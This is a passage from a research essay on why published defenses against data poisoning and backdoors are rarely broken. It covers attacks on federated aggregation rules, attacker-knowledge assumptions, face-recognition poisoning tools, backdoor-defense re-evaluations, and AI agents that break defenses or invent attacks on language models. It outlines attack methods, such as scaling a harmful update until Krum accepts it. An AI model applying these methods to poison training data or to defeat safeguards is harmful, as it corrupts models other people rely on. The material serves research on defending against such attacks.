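where w is the model that the server would compute without an attack, w′ is the model it computes with one, and s records whether each parameter was about to rise or fall. The attacker thus pushes every parameter backward, and the small setbacks add up over many rounds. Against Krum, the compromised clients all send nearly identical updates, so that each has several very close neighbors. (Koh and colleagues had fooled a nearest-neighbor filter with repeated points in the same way.) The attacker starts with a very harmful update and halves its size until Krum would select it.

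With 20 of 100 clients compromised and a neural network learning to read handwritten digits, the error rates were:

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | New attack, seeing only compromised clients | New attack, seeing all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Flipping the labels on the compromised clients' data, an older and simpler attack, had no effect on two of the three rules. Fang and colleagues report that the attack on Krum also works against Bulyan. They point out that the asymptotic guarantees behind these rules remain true, but such guarantees ignore constant factors, so a model can satisfy them and still be useless.

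The same paper directly compares its attack with bilevel poisoning. A leading bilevel attack ran for ten days on one graphics processor and produced 240 poisoned examples for a simple linear classifier. When the compromised clients were given these examples, Krum's error rose from 23% to at most 25%. The paper's own attack raised it to 85%.

Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr published a stronger attack in 2021. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) explains that the attack starts from the average honest update and adds as much of a harmful direction as the aggregation rule will accept. Fang's team had used the same harmful direction for every dataset and added a less than optimal amount of it.

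Researchers proposed Krum, trimmed mean, median and Bulyan in 2017 and 2018, and attackers had beaten all four by the end of 2019. Attackers have continued to break defenses since then. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), an overview of distributed learning, describes an arms race in which new attacks soon get past each defense. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) uses feedback from aggregation to adjust how much of each update is harmful and how much is camouflage. This raised the attack success rate by 47% on average against nine robust aggregation defenses, but the average doesn't show how many of the nine failed. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) extends adaptive attacks to systems in which clients add noise to protect their privacy.

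Some newer defenses have the server try out each update on its own small, clean dataset. Fang and colleagues tested an early version of this idea. It fully protected trimmed mean from the attack designed for that rule, but with Krum the error under attack was still 58%.

### 250 million phones

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later joined two researchers at Google to argue that such attacks hardly matter in practice. Earlier work usually assumed that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

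Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only alter the data on a device, and 0.01% for one who breaks into the device and writes the updates directly. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 each.

The server also picks only a few clients in each round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% are compromised, about one round in 200 includes a dishonest client, and the rounds without one undo much of the damage. With a robust rule, the best attacks lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point at these realistic levels. Even a very simple rule that shrinks oversized updates was enough. Plain averaging did better than its reputation suggests, but not in every case. Attackers who wrote their own updates cut accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on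 a dataset of purchases.

This is a good reason not to worry about Gboard, but the defenses were still broken. Krum's designers claimed it could withstand nearly half of the clients being malicious, and the attacks succeeded with a fifth. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that the robust rules fall well short of their theoretical guarantees. They also studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results don't cover backdoors like the one Baruch and colleagues planted.

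Fang and colleagues had found that their attacks need more than about 10% to 15% of the clients, so the two teams mostly disagree about how hard it is to get that many. Fang's team expected attackers to register large numbers of fake devices. Shejwalkar's team assumed that a competent operator would prevent this, and that an operator that can't should fix its account security first.

### Differences besides the cost

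Breaks are more common in both fields, as the cost explanation predicts. But the attackers have other advantages there as well.

In the graph experiments, the network makes its predictions on the same poisoned graph it was trained on. A fake citation attached to a test paper can mislead the network at test time even if it did no harm during training, so some of the success of graph poisoning is due to evasion. Poisoned training images can affect predictions only through training, unless the attack also puts a trigger on the test image.

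Attackers in federated learning gain power as well as information. An attacker who writes the updates can send any numbers, including ones that no training data could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but a dishonest client can report a million. The ten-day comparison by Fang and colleagues therefore mixes two effects, since their attack needed less computation than the bilevel one and was also less constrained.

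The defenses also differ in what they are supposed to do. A rule that is said to withstand anything just under half of the clients might do is easy to refute with one experiment, as were the precise claims made for evasion defenses. Most of these defenses are meant to preserve general accuracy, whereas the shortage of published breaks is clearest among backdoor defenses.

The compute needed for testing does not fully explain how long graph defenses went unbroken. Jaccard-GCN, a defense published in 2019, was later broken with half an hour's work. Small graph networks took just as little compute to train in 2019, but almost nobody did that work for about three years.

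## What a poisoning attacker may fairly be assumed to know

Publishing a break takes more than computing time, because the attack must also stay within the powers that the defense was meant to withstand. Evasion researchers mostly agree that the attacker may know everything about the finished model. Poisoning researchers have no such agreement, partly because the attacker has to act before the model is finished.

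### Who moves last

In evasion, the defender commits to a model and the attacker then adapts to it, as Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). In poisoning, the attacker commits first. Once someone has copied the poisoned data, the attacker can't change that copy, while the trainer can still choose the architecture, training method and defense, and can later retrain with different ones.

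Moving last is never a disadvantage for someone who can see what the other side did. Let S(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defense d. Then

max over a of [min over d of S(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of S(a, d)]

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker picks an attack first and the trainer responds with the best defense against it. On the right, the trainer picks a defense first and the attacker responds. The inequality holds because, for any attack a and defense d, the best defense against a limits the attacker to at most S(a, d), and the best attack on d achieves at least S(a, d).

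The difference can be large. Suppose there are two filters and two kinds of poison, each designed to get past one filter (the success rates are invented):

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Poison designed for A | 90% | 10% |
| Poison designed for B | 10% | 90% |

The attacker succeeds 90% of the time when they know the filter, but only 10% of the time when the trainer knows the poison. If the trainer moves last but doesn't know which poison is in the data, they can only guess, and the attacker succeeds half the time.

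Most trainers have to guess what attack they face, if any. The defense paper *TraceGuard* (2026) assumes that the trainer doesn't know whether the data contains poison, how much there is, or what behavior the attacker wants. Geiping and colleagues note that trainers can adjust to indiscriminate poisoning, because it visibly lowers accuracy, but not to backdoor or targeted attacks.

A trainer who always uses a well-known published defense gives up the advantage altogether, because the attacker can read the paper before making the poison. A backdoor attacker can also act again at test time. Zhu and colleagues reactivated repaired backdoors by changing the trigger after the defender had finished.

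### The defense and its settings

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker knows which defense the trainer uses, and security researchers generally accept a break that relies on this knowledge. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for even studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to expose the weakest detectors. They later regretted not making this clear and asked people to stop citing the paper to support the assumption that an attacker is unaware of the defense.

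Poisoning researchers follow the rule less consistently. Abad and colleagues found that 67% of the backdoor defenses at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker, compared with 55% at AI conferences. In the main threat model of *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the attacker can alter the dataset but knows neither the architecture nor the loss function. Only an appendix considers an attacker who is aware of the defense. *TraceGuard* assumes an attacker who knows the exact architecture, the training objective, the data sources and the documented defenses, and who also has complete knowledge of TraceGuard itself. An attack that depended on knowing the victim's architecture could refute TraceGuard's claim, but not the other paper's main claim.

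A defense also has settings, such as the cutoff above which a filter discards an example. Carlini and colleagues let defenders keep a secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and if nobody can work it out by querying the system. Encryption keys and fresh randomness qualify. A filter's cutoff might too, if the trainer draws it at random from a published range, but a default value that everyone copies from the same code does not. A break that needs the exact value of a properly secret cutoff is open to dispute. An attacker who doesn't know the cutoff can still keep the poisoned examples well below where it is likely to be, though this weakens the attack somewhat.

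Some attacks succeed even when the attacker doesn't know the defense. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker knows the data, the features and the model, but not the defense, and tries to make the poison inconspicuous. The attack got past existing defenses, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one.

### Architecture, clean data and the random seed

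Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured how much several kinds of knowledge help an attacker. Their attack, StingRay, targets one test input at a time. On images, it is a form of feature collision. Against an Android malware detector, it adds features of one malicious app, such as its requested permissions, to harmless apps, so that the detector learns to treat those features as harmless. The attacker tests the poison on a substitute model and releases only what works there.

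| What the attacker doesn't know | Success on images | Success on malware |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is hidden | 70% | 50% |
| The exact architecture (images); the learning algorithm or its settings (malware) | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Part of the training data | 68% (knows 70% of it) | 27% (knows 10% of it) |
| Some of the input features | 63–71% | 3–12% |

Hiding the architecture barely protected the image classifier. Hiding the algorithm's settings cut the attack's success rate against the malware detector from 50% to 35%, mainly because the attacker didn't know which sets of poison were worth releasing. The poison itself was hardly weaker. When the attacker released every set, including those that had failed in the attacker's own tests, the attack worked 48% of the time.

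An older evasion attack in the same paper depended much more on the architecture. It succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, but only 10% to 20% of the time when the attacker developed it on a different network. A poisoner therefore doesn't always need more inside knowledge than an evasion attacker. This compares only one attack of each kind, though. Cinà and colleagues also list StingRay as an attack on fine-tuning, which is usually easier to poison than training from scratch. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that the success of poisoning attacks depends heavily on the test setup, and that existing methods may not work in realistic setups.

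The most effective secret was the list of features that the malware detector used. An attacker who knew 20% of them succeeded in 79% of trial runs but only 3% of real attacks. Security companies do keep such lists private, but they can't easily replace the features once a list leaks. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, defenders therefore shouldn't rely on keeping the list secret, and an attack that uses it would still count as a break.

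We can reasonably assume the attacker knows the clean training data when the victim uses a public dataset such as CIFAR-10. This is more doubtful when the data is a company's private records. The attacker can collect similar data instead, and attacks that did so succeeded 21% to 29% of the time against the malware detector. A defense that fails only against attackers who have the real data may still be useful to that company, but it is weaker than claimed if it was said to stop those attackers too.

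Without the victim's random seed, an attacker can't repeat the training run exactly. StingRay's attacks on images succeeded 78% of the time in rehearsal and 70% of the time against the real victim, even though the attacker knew everything except the seed. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to the training software, which didn't process the examples in the same order every time.

A trainer can easily change the random seed, so it is fair to assume the attacker doesn't know it. Geiping and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defense, the architecture and the training procedure, but not the initial weights or the random batches, and they call this close to the worst case. Others could reasonably reject a break that works for only one seed. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided that objection in their work on graphs by preparing their poison on networks with several random initializations.

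*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) goes further than any of these by assuming that the attacker knows the model's parameters at every step of training, with the order of the examples fixed. No ordinary poisoner could know those parameters. The assumption suits a mathematical guarantee, because a proof that covers a stronger attacker also covers weaker ones, but it would be a poor basis for claiming to have broken a defense.

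### The exact test picture

In targeted poisoning, the attacker usually also knows the exact input the model is supposed to misclassify. Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks depend on this, although earlier papers hadn't said so explicitly. They object that researchers tune and score such attacks, including gradient matching, on the same test images, which raises the success rate. In some work on indiscriminate poisoning, by contrast, attackers tune their poison on one set of examples and measure the damage on another.

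An attack tuned this way may fail if the picture changes even slightly. A camera won't take exactly the same photograph of a stop sign twice, and the attacker can't know the light and the angle in advance. This is much less of a problem for files. Someone who wants to get a malicious app past a detector knows exactly what the app contains, and the app will be the same when it is tested.

Even for photographs, the objection bears more on how dangerous the attack is than on whether it breaks a defense. Defenses against targeted poisoning are normally supposed to protect a picture the attacker chose beforehand, so if the model misclassifies that picture, the defense has failed to do what its designers claimed.

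This is less of a problem for backdoor attackers, because a trigger gives them control over a whole region of possible inputs instead of a single point (*SAGE*, 2026). Lighting and camera angle can still stop a physical trigger from working, and Cinà and colleagues say few backdoor studies have tested this.

### Control of the data and of training

Some assumptions give the attacker so much power that a successful attack means little. Cinà and colleagues cite two indiscriminate attacks in which the attacker alters almost the entire training set, and remark that their success isn't surprising.

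Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared research assumptions about attackers with answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. In thirteen of sixteen poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, the attacker altered more than 30%. Most participants took either a large share of their data from public sources or none, and few took 10% to 30%. Only 4.7% reported that outsiders could access both the training data and the model's inputs, which a backdoor attack requires.

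That last figure is probably too low, because an attacker can also tamper with a public source before a company copies it. About 10% of the participants who kept their training data closed had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources.

White-box evasion looks no more realistic in the same survey, where only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs. Researchers still counted white-box breaks of evasion defenses, because the designers had claimed their defenses would withstand an attacker with that access. So an unrealistic attack can still count as a break.

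Control of training is the greatest power on the list, although the finished model must still do well on the user's own accuracy tests. Assuming an attacker has this control is fairly realistic, since 48.1% of the participants fine-tuned models made by third parties. As with Tan and Shokri's attack, a break that relies on controlling training should count against a defense that inspects or repairs finished models, but whether it counts against a filter for training data is disputed.

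### Secret, or not yet decided

One argument for assuming a knowledgeable attacker is that a defense that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one, while the reverse doesn't follow. Cinà and colleagues accept this and recommend evaluating defenses under full knowledge, though they also want attack papers to use assumptions less favorable to the attacker. These recommendations are compatible because researchers need a realistic attacker to estimate how much harm an attack would do in practice, but need the strongest attacker a defense is supposed to stop when they test that defense.

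However, Kerckhoffs' principle doesn't fully apply to poisoning. It covers facts that a defender is trying to hide, but the trainer may not have chosen an architecture yet when the attacker acts. Someone who posts poisoned pictures today can't steal the design of a model that a company will invent in two years.

How much an attacker's uncertainty about the training setup protects trainers depends on whom the attacker wants to hit. Many trainers use standard open-source architectures, which Suciu and colleagues say makes the attacker's job easier. An attacker who doesn't care which trainer they hit can target the most common setup. Poisoning one particular company that changes its methods often is much harder, and making data that will fool every future model is harder still.

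### Photos meant to confuse face recognition

Fawkes and LowKey were presented as tools for that last task. Companies collect photos from the web to train face recognition systems. The tools slightly alter a person's photos before they go online, so that a system trained on them won't recognize the same person in an ordinary photo, such as one from a security camera. Technically, the person is the poisoner and the company is the defender. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and by April 2021 people had downloaded it more than 500,000 times.

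A typical system uses a network g to turn each photo into a list of numbers. It then gives a new photo x the name attached to whichever stored photo x′ has the smallest distance

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Fawkes and LowKey are designed to make g represent the stored photos misleadingly, so that new photos of the person end up closer to someone else's. Both assume no knowledge of which network the company uses, so they compute the changes on publicly known ones and rely on the effect carrying over.

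Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They ran each test 20 times, each time altering all the stored photos of a different person. A standard network then failed to recognize the person in 55% to 77% of new photos, compared with 8% for people who hadn't used the tools.

One of the trainer's two ways to win was to adapt. The team ran the tools on photos of half the celebrities and taught the network to recognize each person in both the original and the altered versions. People who used the tools were then no harder to recognize than anyone else. This is easier than adversarial training, in which the attack keeps changing along with the network, because nobody can change a photo the company has already copied. The team also trained a detector that found 99.8% of the altered photos and was almost never wrong when it flagged one.

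The trainer could also wait for better networks. The first version of Fawkes fooled only the network used to develop it. An updated version, released in April 2021, fooled its new target every time but failed against MagFace, a network published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the team had fine-tuned on faces.

CLIP is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, so someone could design a new tool to fool it, but that tool wouldn't help with photos the company already has. The new version of Fawkes alone fooled one network every time, but when half of a person's photos came from the old version and half from the new one, the same network's error rate was only 6%.

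The experiments used tidy photo collections with only one person resisting at a time, which may have made the trainer's job easier. But they also assumed that every stored photo was altered. Most people already have unaltered photos online, and even one weakened the protection considerably.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that a similar method cut a system's accuracy on the protected people to 8%, half the accuracy under an earlier method. A result like this describes one training method at one time, but the protection has to last as long as the person's face stays recognizable.

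Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention that giving each user's tool its own secret randomness might stop a trainer from adapting. Nobody had built such a tool, and it wouldn't stop a trainer who waits.

### What moving last is worth

The side that moves last seems to win most of the time. Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break many evasion defenses, wrote the face recognition paper with two others. In both kinds of work, they moved last against a published method that could no longer be changed. In federated learning, too, attackers who could adapt in every round beat the early aggregation rules.

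The side that moves last, whether attacker or defender, doesn't always win. Adversarial training kept its claimed accuracy in 2018 against attackers who knew everything about it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that a trainer can't filter out even after learning exactly how the attacker made it. Moving last helps only if a good answer to the other side's move exists and the last mover can find it. The companies in the face recognition case had both advantages, since they could download the tools and see which people their system failed to recognize. A trainer with a hidden backdoor usually has neither a copy of the attack nor any visible failures to study.

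Breaking a published poisoning defense shows that an attacker who expects that defense can beat trainers who stick to it, but not that the attacker would beat trainers who switch defenses. It still counts as a break, because the published claim was about that particular defense.

The order of moves also affects the successes designers report. When they test a new defense on old attacks, they move last, and unlike a real trainer they know exactly which poison is in the data. Abad and colleagues found that the five attacks most often used to test backdoor defenses all date from 2021 or earlier. In the example with two filters, such a test measures the 10% but not the 90%.

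Disputes about what an attacker may know can lower the number of accepted breaks. A strict judge might object, for instance, that Koh and colleagues used the test data to design their poison. But rejecting every doubtful entry would only shorten a list of ten to seventeen. It would not explain why roughly thirty breaks are missing for the backdoor defenses of 2021 to 2023. These disputes could explain that gap directly only if there were many successful attacks on those defenses that people refuse to count, and the disputed attacks found so far mostly beat the same few famous defenses.

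Disputes over how much an attacker can be assumed to know may matter mainly because they discourage people from trying to break poisoning defenses. A researcher can spend days on an attack and then be told that it assumed too much knowledge, whereas researchers attacking evasion defenses in 2018 knew beforehand what would count as a break.

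## Who tests published defenses, and why there has been no mass re-evaluation

Researchers may gain little from breaking a defense, even when nobody disputes the result. Most people who could break defenses don't try, and many of the evasion defenses known to fail were broken by one person, Nicholas Carlini. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) says he has broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that papers he had co-written had probably broken more evasion defenses for image classifiers than all other papers combined. He thought this was mostly because he enjoys the work and gets to the defenses before other people do.

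If that is right, the evasion record would be less than half as long without his papers. This overstates his effect, because others would eventually have broken some of the same defenses. But poisoning has had no comparable researcher. The ten to seventeen broken defenses counted so far come from six papers led by six different people. Part of the difference between the two records may therefore be due to what one productive researcher happened to enjoy. This is conjecture and would be hard to test.

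There is no shortage of people with the skill. Carlini estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of people could break the evasion defenses that top security conferences accept, and finds it "wild" that dozens aren't racing to do it. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next one before he does. (The offer covers only evasion defenses, so a broken backdoor defense earns no dinner.)

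### An hour of work and nine weeks of argument

Breaking a defense can involve more than attacking it, as the example in Carlini's post shows. The defense's designers claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker may change each pixel by up to half the brightness range. That is impossible because such an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, and with ten digits to choose from, no classifier can then be right more than about 10% of the time.

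Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code, and accuracy fell to zero. He said in the interview that the work took an hour or two. The designers replied with a new component that their paper hadn't described, and he broke that too by changing one line. They then said another fix existed. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks and appealed to the conference's program chairs, but didn't get the details. He then published the post, although several people he respects had tried to talk him out of it. Three weeks later the designers sent the new code, and he broke it by removing one line.

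Attacking a poisoning defense and arguing over the result would probably take longer than for a test-time defense. Each revised version would need new training runs, and the designers could also reply that the attacker knew too much.

According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers typically don't count breaking a single evasion defense as a research contribution. Published attack papers instead tend to identify a new kind of failure and use it to break eight, ten or thirteen defenses at once. So researchers broke evasion defenses in large batches from 2017 to 2020 partly because of what reviewers would accept.

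Evasion defenses were easier to evaluate in batches because many of them obstructed the same gradient. Poisoning defenses rely on more varied assumptions, which probably makes it harder to collect enough breaks for a paper, though nobody has measured this effect. The closest example of a batch evaluation is Qi and colleagues' attack on four filters that all look for the same kind of separation inside the network.

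Poisoning researchers can also get published by inventing an attack and listing the defenses it gets past in a table. Few of the attacks in Cinà and colleagues' survey get credit for breaking defenses. This may be because new attacks are rewarded more than refutations, or because inventing an attack is easier. The rewards might also explain why attackers keep beating the same defenses, if reviewers are more impressed when an attack beats a defense they recognize, but there is no direct evidence that they are.

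The designers of a defense have even less reason to find its weaknesses. Carlini pointed out in 2020 that someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. He thought good tests take time that nobody requires designers to spend, not that people deliberately run weak ones. Reviewers of these papers often have no experience attacking defenses.

### A proposal for refutations, and what NeurIPS did instead

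Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They argue that the large machine-learning conferences have no editors who can correct or withdraw a paper after accepting it. They also argue that reviewers are often indifferent to a critique because they don't care about the work it criticizes, and that, less commonly, reviewers have ties to that work. The proposed track would have its own reviewing standards, let the criticized authors respond, and link each critique to the paper it concerns.

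Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence is mostly individual cases, and they admit relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience because little peer-reviewed evidence exists. One researcher discovered that a new training method had only beaten a badly tuned competitor, but described this only on Twitter, saying the research community wouldn't value a paper about it. Another sent a critique to a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and still had to argue hard against indifferent reviewers. A published critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper itself. The main cases come from areas such as privacy, optimization and neuroscience, not from poisoning.

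Some of their own examples also show that refutations can succeed. A 2021 study that questioned the progress reported in more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning won an award. The 2018 study of nine evasion defenses appeared at ICML, one of the three main machine-learning conferences. Large refutations with a general lesson seem to be published and recognized, so the remaining problem is how to publish small ones.

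Refutations can be wrong too. One team announced that an evasion defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. Someone testing a poisoning defense could easily train the defended model with unsuitable settings and wrongly blame the defense.

NeurIPS, another of the three conferences, published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers. No major conference appears to have created the proposed track since. NeurIPS made two related changes for 2026, but its announcements don't mention the proposal, so there is no evidence that the proposal led to them.

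The first change lets authors label a paper as "Negative Results". NeurIPS (2026) gives two examples, one proving that a risk score can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once and the other showing that the usual theories can't explain why neural networks do well on new data. Neither example refutes a particular method. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines require such a paper to offer deeper analysis than a failed experiment, change how people approach an important question, and contradict a popular belief. A paper that broke one obscure backdoor filter would probably fail the last two requirements, though one that broke fifteen well-regarded filters might pass.

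The second change made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track. NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, says that reproducibility studies are "not easily rewarded by the ML community's standard metric of novelty". This is better evidence than another anecdote because a conference is confirming the complaint about its own field, but it is not a measurement.

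The track will do little for older defenses. Under the rules in NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must concern papers published in 2025 or later. That excludes 145 of the 181 backdoor defenses that Abad and colleagues counted, including all 90 from 2021 to 2023, where breaks are rarest. A study must also be accepted by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, before it is presented at the conference, and it is not included in the conference proceedings. The first papers are due to appear in Sydney from December 6, 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

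Weak incentives can explain why there are few tests in both fields but not, by themselves, the difference between the fields, because evasion researchers face the same reviewers. Something else would have to have made the work worthwhile in evasion research, such as an easy attack that worked on many defenses or a few people who enjoyed using it.

### How designers test backdoor defenses

Abad and colleagues' review from November 2025 is the closest thing to a mass re-evaluation of poisoning defenses. They read 183 papers by hand, recorded how each paper's defense had been tested, and ran some of the defenses themselves.

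| Practice | Share of the 183 papers |
|---|---|
| Provides source code | about 80% |
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images | over 73% |
| Considers an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
| Tests on ImageNet-1K, over a million larger photographs | about 20% |
| Reports how inconspicuous the attack is | 5% |
| Reports how long the defense takes to run | about 5% |

A typical paper used three datasets, one to three kinds of network and at most five attacks. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. The five defenses most often used for comparison are also old, the newest dating from 2021. A designer can therefore report an improvement without testing any attack or competing defense from the past four years.

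In Abad and colleagues' data, 58% of designers consider attackers who know how the defense works, yet the paper's introduction states that designers "almost never" test against such attackers. The 58% is the better figure to rely on because it comes from the count. It may include some papers that only discuss such an attacker, but the review's description of its method lists "whether an adaptive attacker was tested" as the item recorded.

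For about 77 defenses, not even the designers ran an adaptive attack. The designers of the other 106 did, but that is weak reassurance, because ten of the thirteen evasion defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also been tested adaptively by their designers.

### Sixteen defenses, five old attacks

Abad and colleagues chose defenses with working code, covering each major type and favoring recent ones. (The paper gives the number of defenses as sixteen in its abstract and list, but fifteen in other places.) They used five published attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus), four network designs and three datasets. For most attacks, they poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. They also ran each defense on clean data.

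The 2,798 runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing, about an hour and a half each. This total excludes runs that timed out and runs for two of the defenses. Including preparation and mistakes, the project used up a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

Many defenses did badly outside the conditions they were designed for. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift stopped the attacks and left a useful model, cutting the attack success rate to 1% or less with accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The others either failed to stop the attacks or left the model useless. Some defenses also did much worse when more of the data was poisoned. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average attack success rate against Spectral Signatures rose from 41% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 95% with 20%.

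The Narcissus attack, which leaves every label correct, was especially hard to stop. On CIFAR-100, the defenses that reduced its success rate the most also reduced accuracy to single digits, but a defense called Trap and Replace kept the success rate to about 22% with an accuracy of about 53%.

Some of these results reflect the defenses' settings more than their security. Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default values in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. On CIFAR-100 training data that contained no poison, a defense called AIBD left a model with an average accuracy of 3.6%, which made it practically useless even without an attack. Metasift, the only defense that succeeded on ImageNet-1K, left 12.6% accuracy on the same clean CIFAR-100 data. Either Metasift suits ImageNet-1K far better than CIFAR-100, or it needs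 to be adjusted for each dataset.

Chance also affected the results. When the team repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defense, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defenses.

### What the 2018 study did differently

None of this matches the 2018 re-evaluation of evasion defenses, in which each of nine defenses faced an attack designed to defeat it. Abad and colleagues ran the same five attacks against every defense they tested. A defense that stops all five could still fail against an attack designed to defeat it. SPECTRE, for example, caught the older attacks but missed the one designed to evade filters like it.

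A failure in these experiments isn't necessarily a break either. The defenses make different assumptions about the attacker, and Abad and colleagues say that they followed no particular threat model. For example, a filter for untrusted data could fail against WaNet without contradicting any claim made for it. To show that a failure is a break, someone would have to check what the designers had promised, choose settings they would accept, and keep the attacker within their stated limits. In 2018, those limits could be stated in one sentence.

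BackdoorBench, an earlier project, has the same limitation. According to Abad and colleagues, it compares twelve defenses in one framework under standard conditions and a narrow range of threat models. Using the same tests for every defense is useful for ranking them, but an adaptive attack has to be designed for the specific defense, so no standard set of tests can replace it.

Standard tests reveal more about evasion defenses than about poisoning defenses. AutoAttack is a fixed program, but it computes new changes for every image from the outputs of the model it is attacking, so its adversarial examples adapt to the defense to some extent. The yellow square in BadNets stays the same whatever the defender does. A poisoning test that adapted as AutoAttack does would have to retrain the defended model many times and revise the poison after each attempt. That would take far more computation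 than AutoAttack, and no such tool is in general use.

Computing time alone doesn't explain why nobody has properly tested a batch of defenses by hand. Earlier experiments suggested that a serious attempt to get past a data filter on small images takes about four days on one processor. At that rate, the 170 days that Abad and colleagues spent would have been enough for attempts on about 40 defenses. Someone could also follow the 2018 rule and test every backdoor defense from a single conference. NeurIPS accepted 17 in 2023, which would take about 68 days. Large images or unusually slow defenses would raise the total, and a few of the 17 might need a different approach. Still, at least one academic group had enough computing time and used it on standard attacks, which need much less thought per defense.

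### What AI agents managed in 2025

If a lack of skilled labor has prevented a mass re-evaluation, AI agents might supply that labor. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether language models can break evasion defenses on their own. An agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images, with the changes kept within a fixed limit. In the March 2025 version, Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it reduced the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

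Assembling the benchmark showed that much of the work of testing defenses has nothing to do with attacking them. The team started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied evasion defenses with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The team got defenses from 46 papers working, in 51 versions, and added 24 simplified defenses from a course for people learning to attack them. About 80% of backdoor papers provide code, but some of it may also fail to run.

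The agents had trouble with the same chores. They worked in four stages: run the defense, compute a gradient through it, try a single-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the early models on real code, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a usable gradient. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a software library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't contain. Giving a model the paper that described a successful attack on a defense didn't help much.

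By the final version in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported better results:

| Agent | Real research code | Simplified course code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

These figures are out of date, because the models in the table are several generations old and most of their early failures involved programming, at which later models are much better. No scores for 2026 models seem to be available. The attacks were also cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in the March version, depending on the model.

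More recent work uses agents to invent attacks rather than apply known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents building on a library of existing methods designed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 earlier attacks. The agents did much worse without the library.

Neither project is a mass re-evaluation of poisoning defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* covers only evasion and warns against treating a successful attack in the benchmark as a definitive break, because its implementations may simplify a defense or use poor settings.

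### Saved labor and unpaid computing

An AI agent can read a defense paper, repair its code, suggest a weakness and program an attack, but it still has to train the network to find out whether the poison works. How much agents help therefore depends on whether training costs more than the rest of the work.

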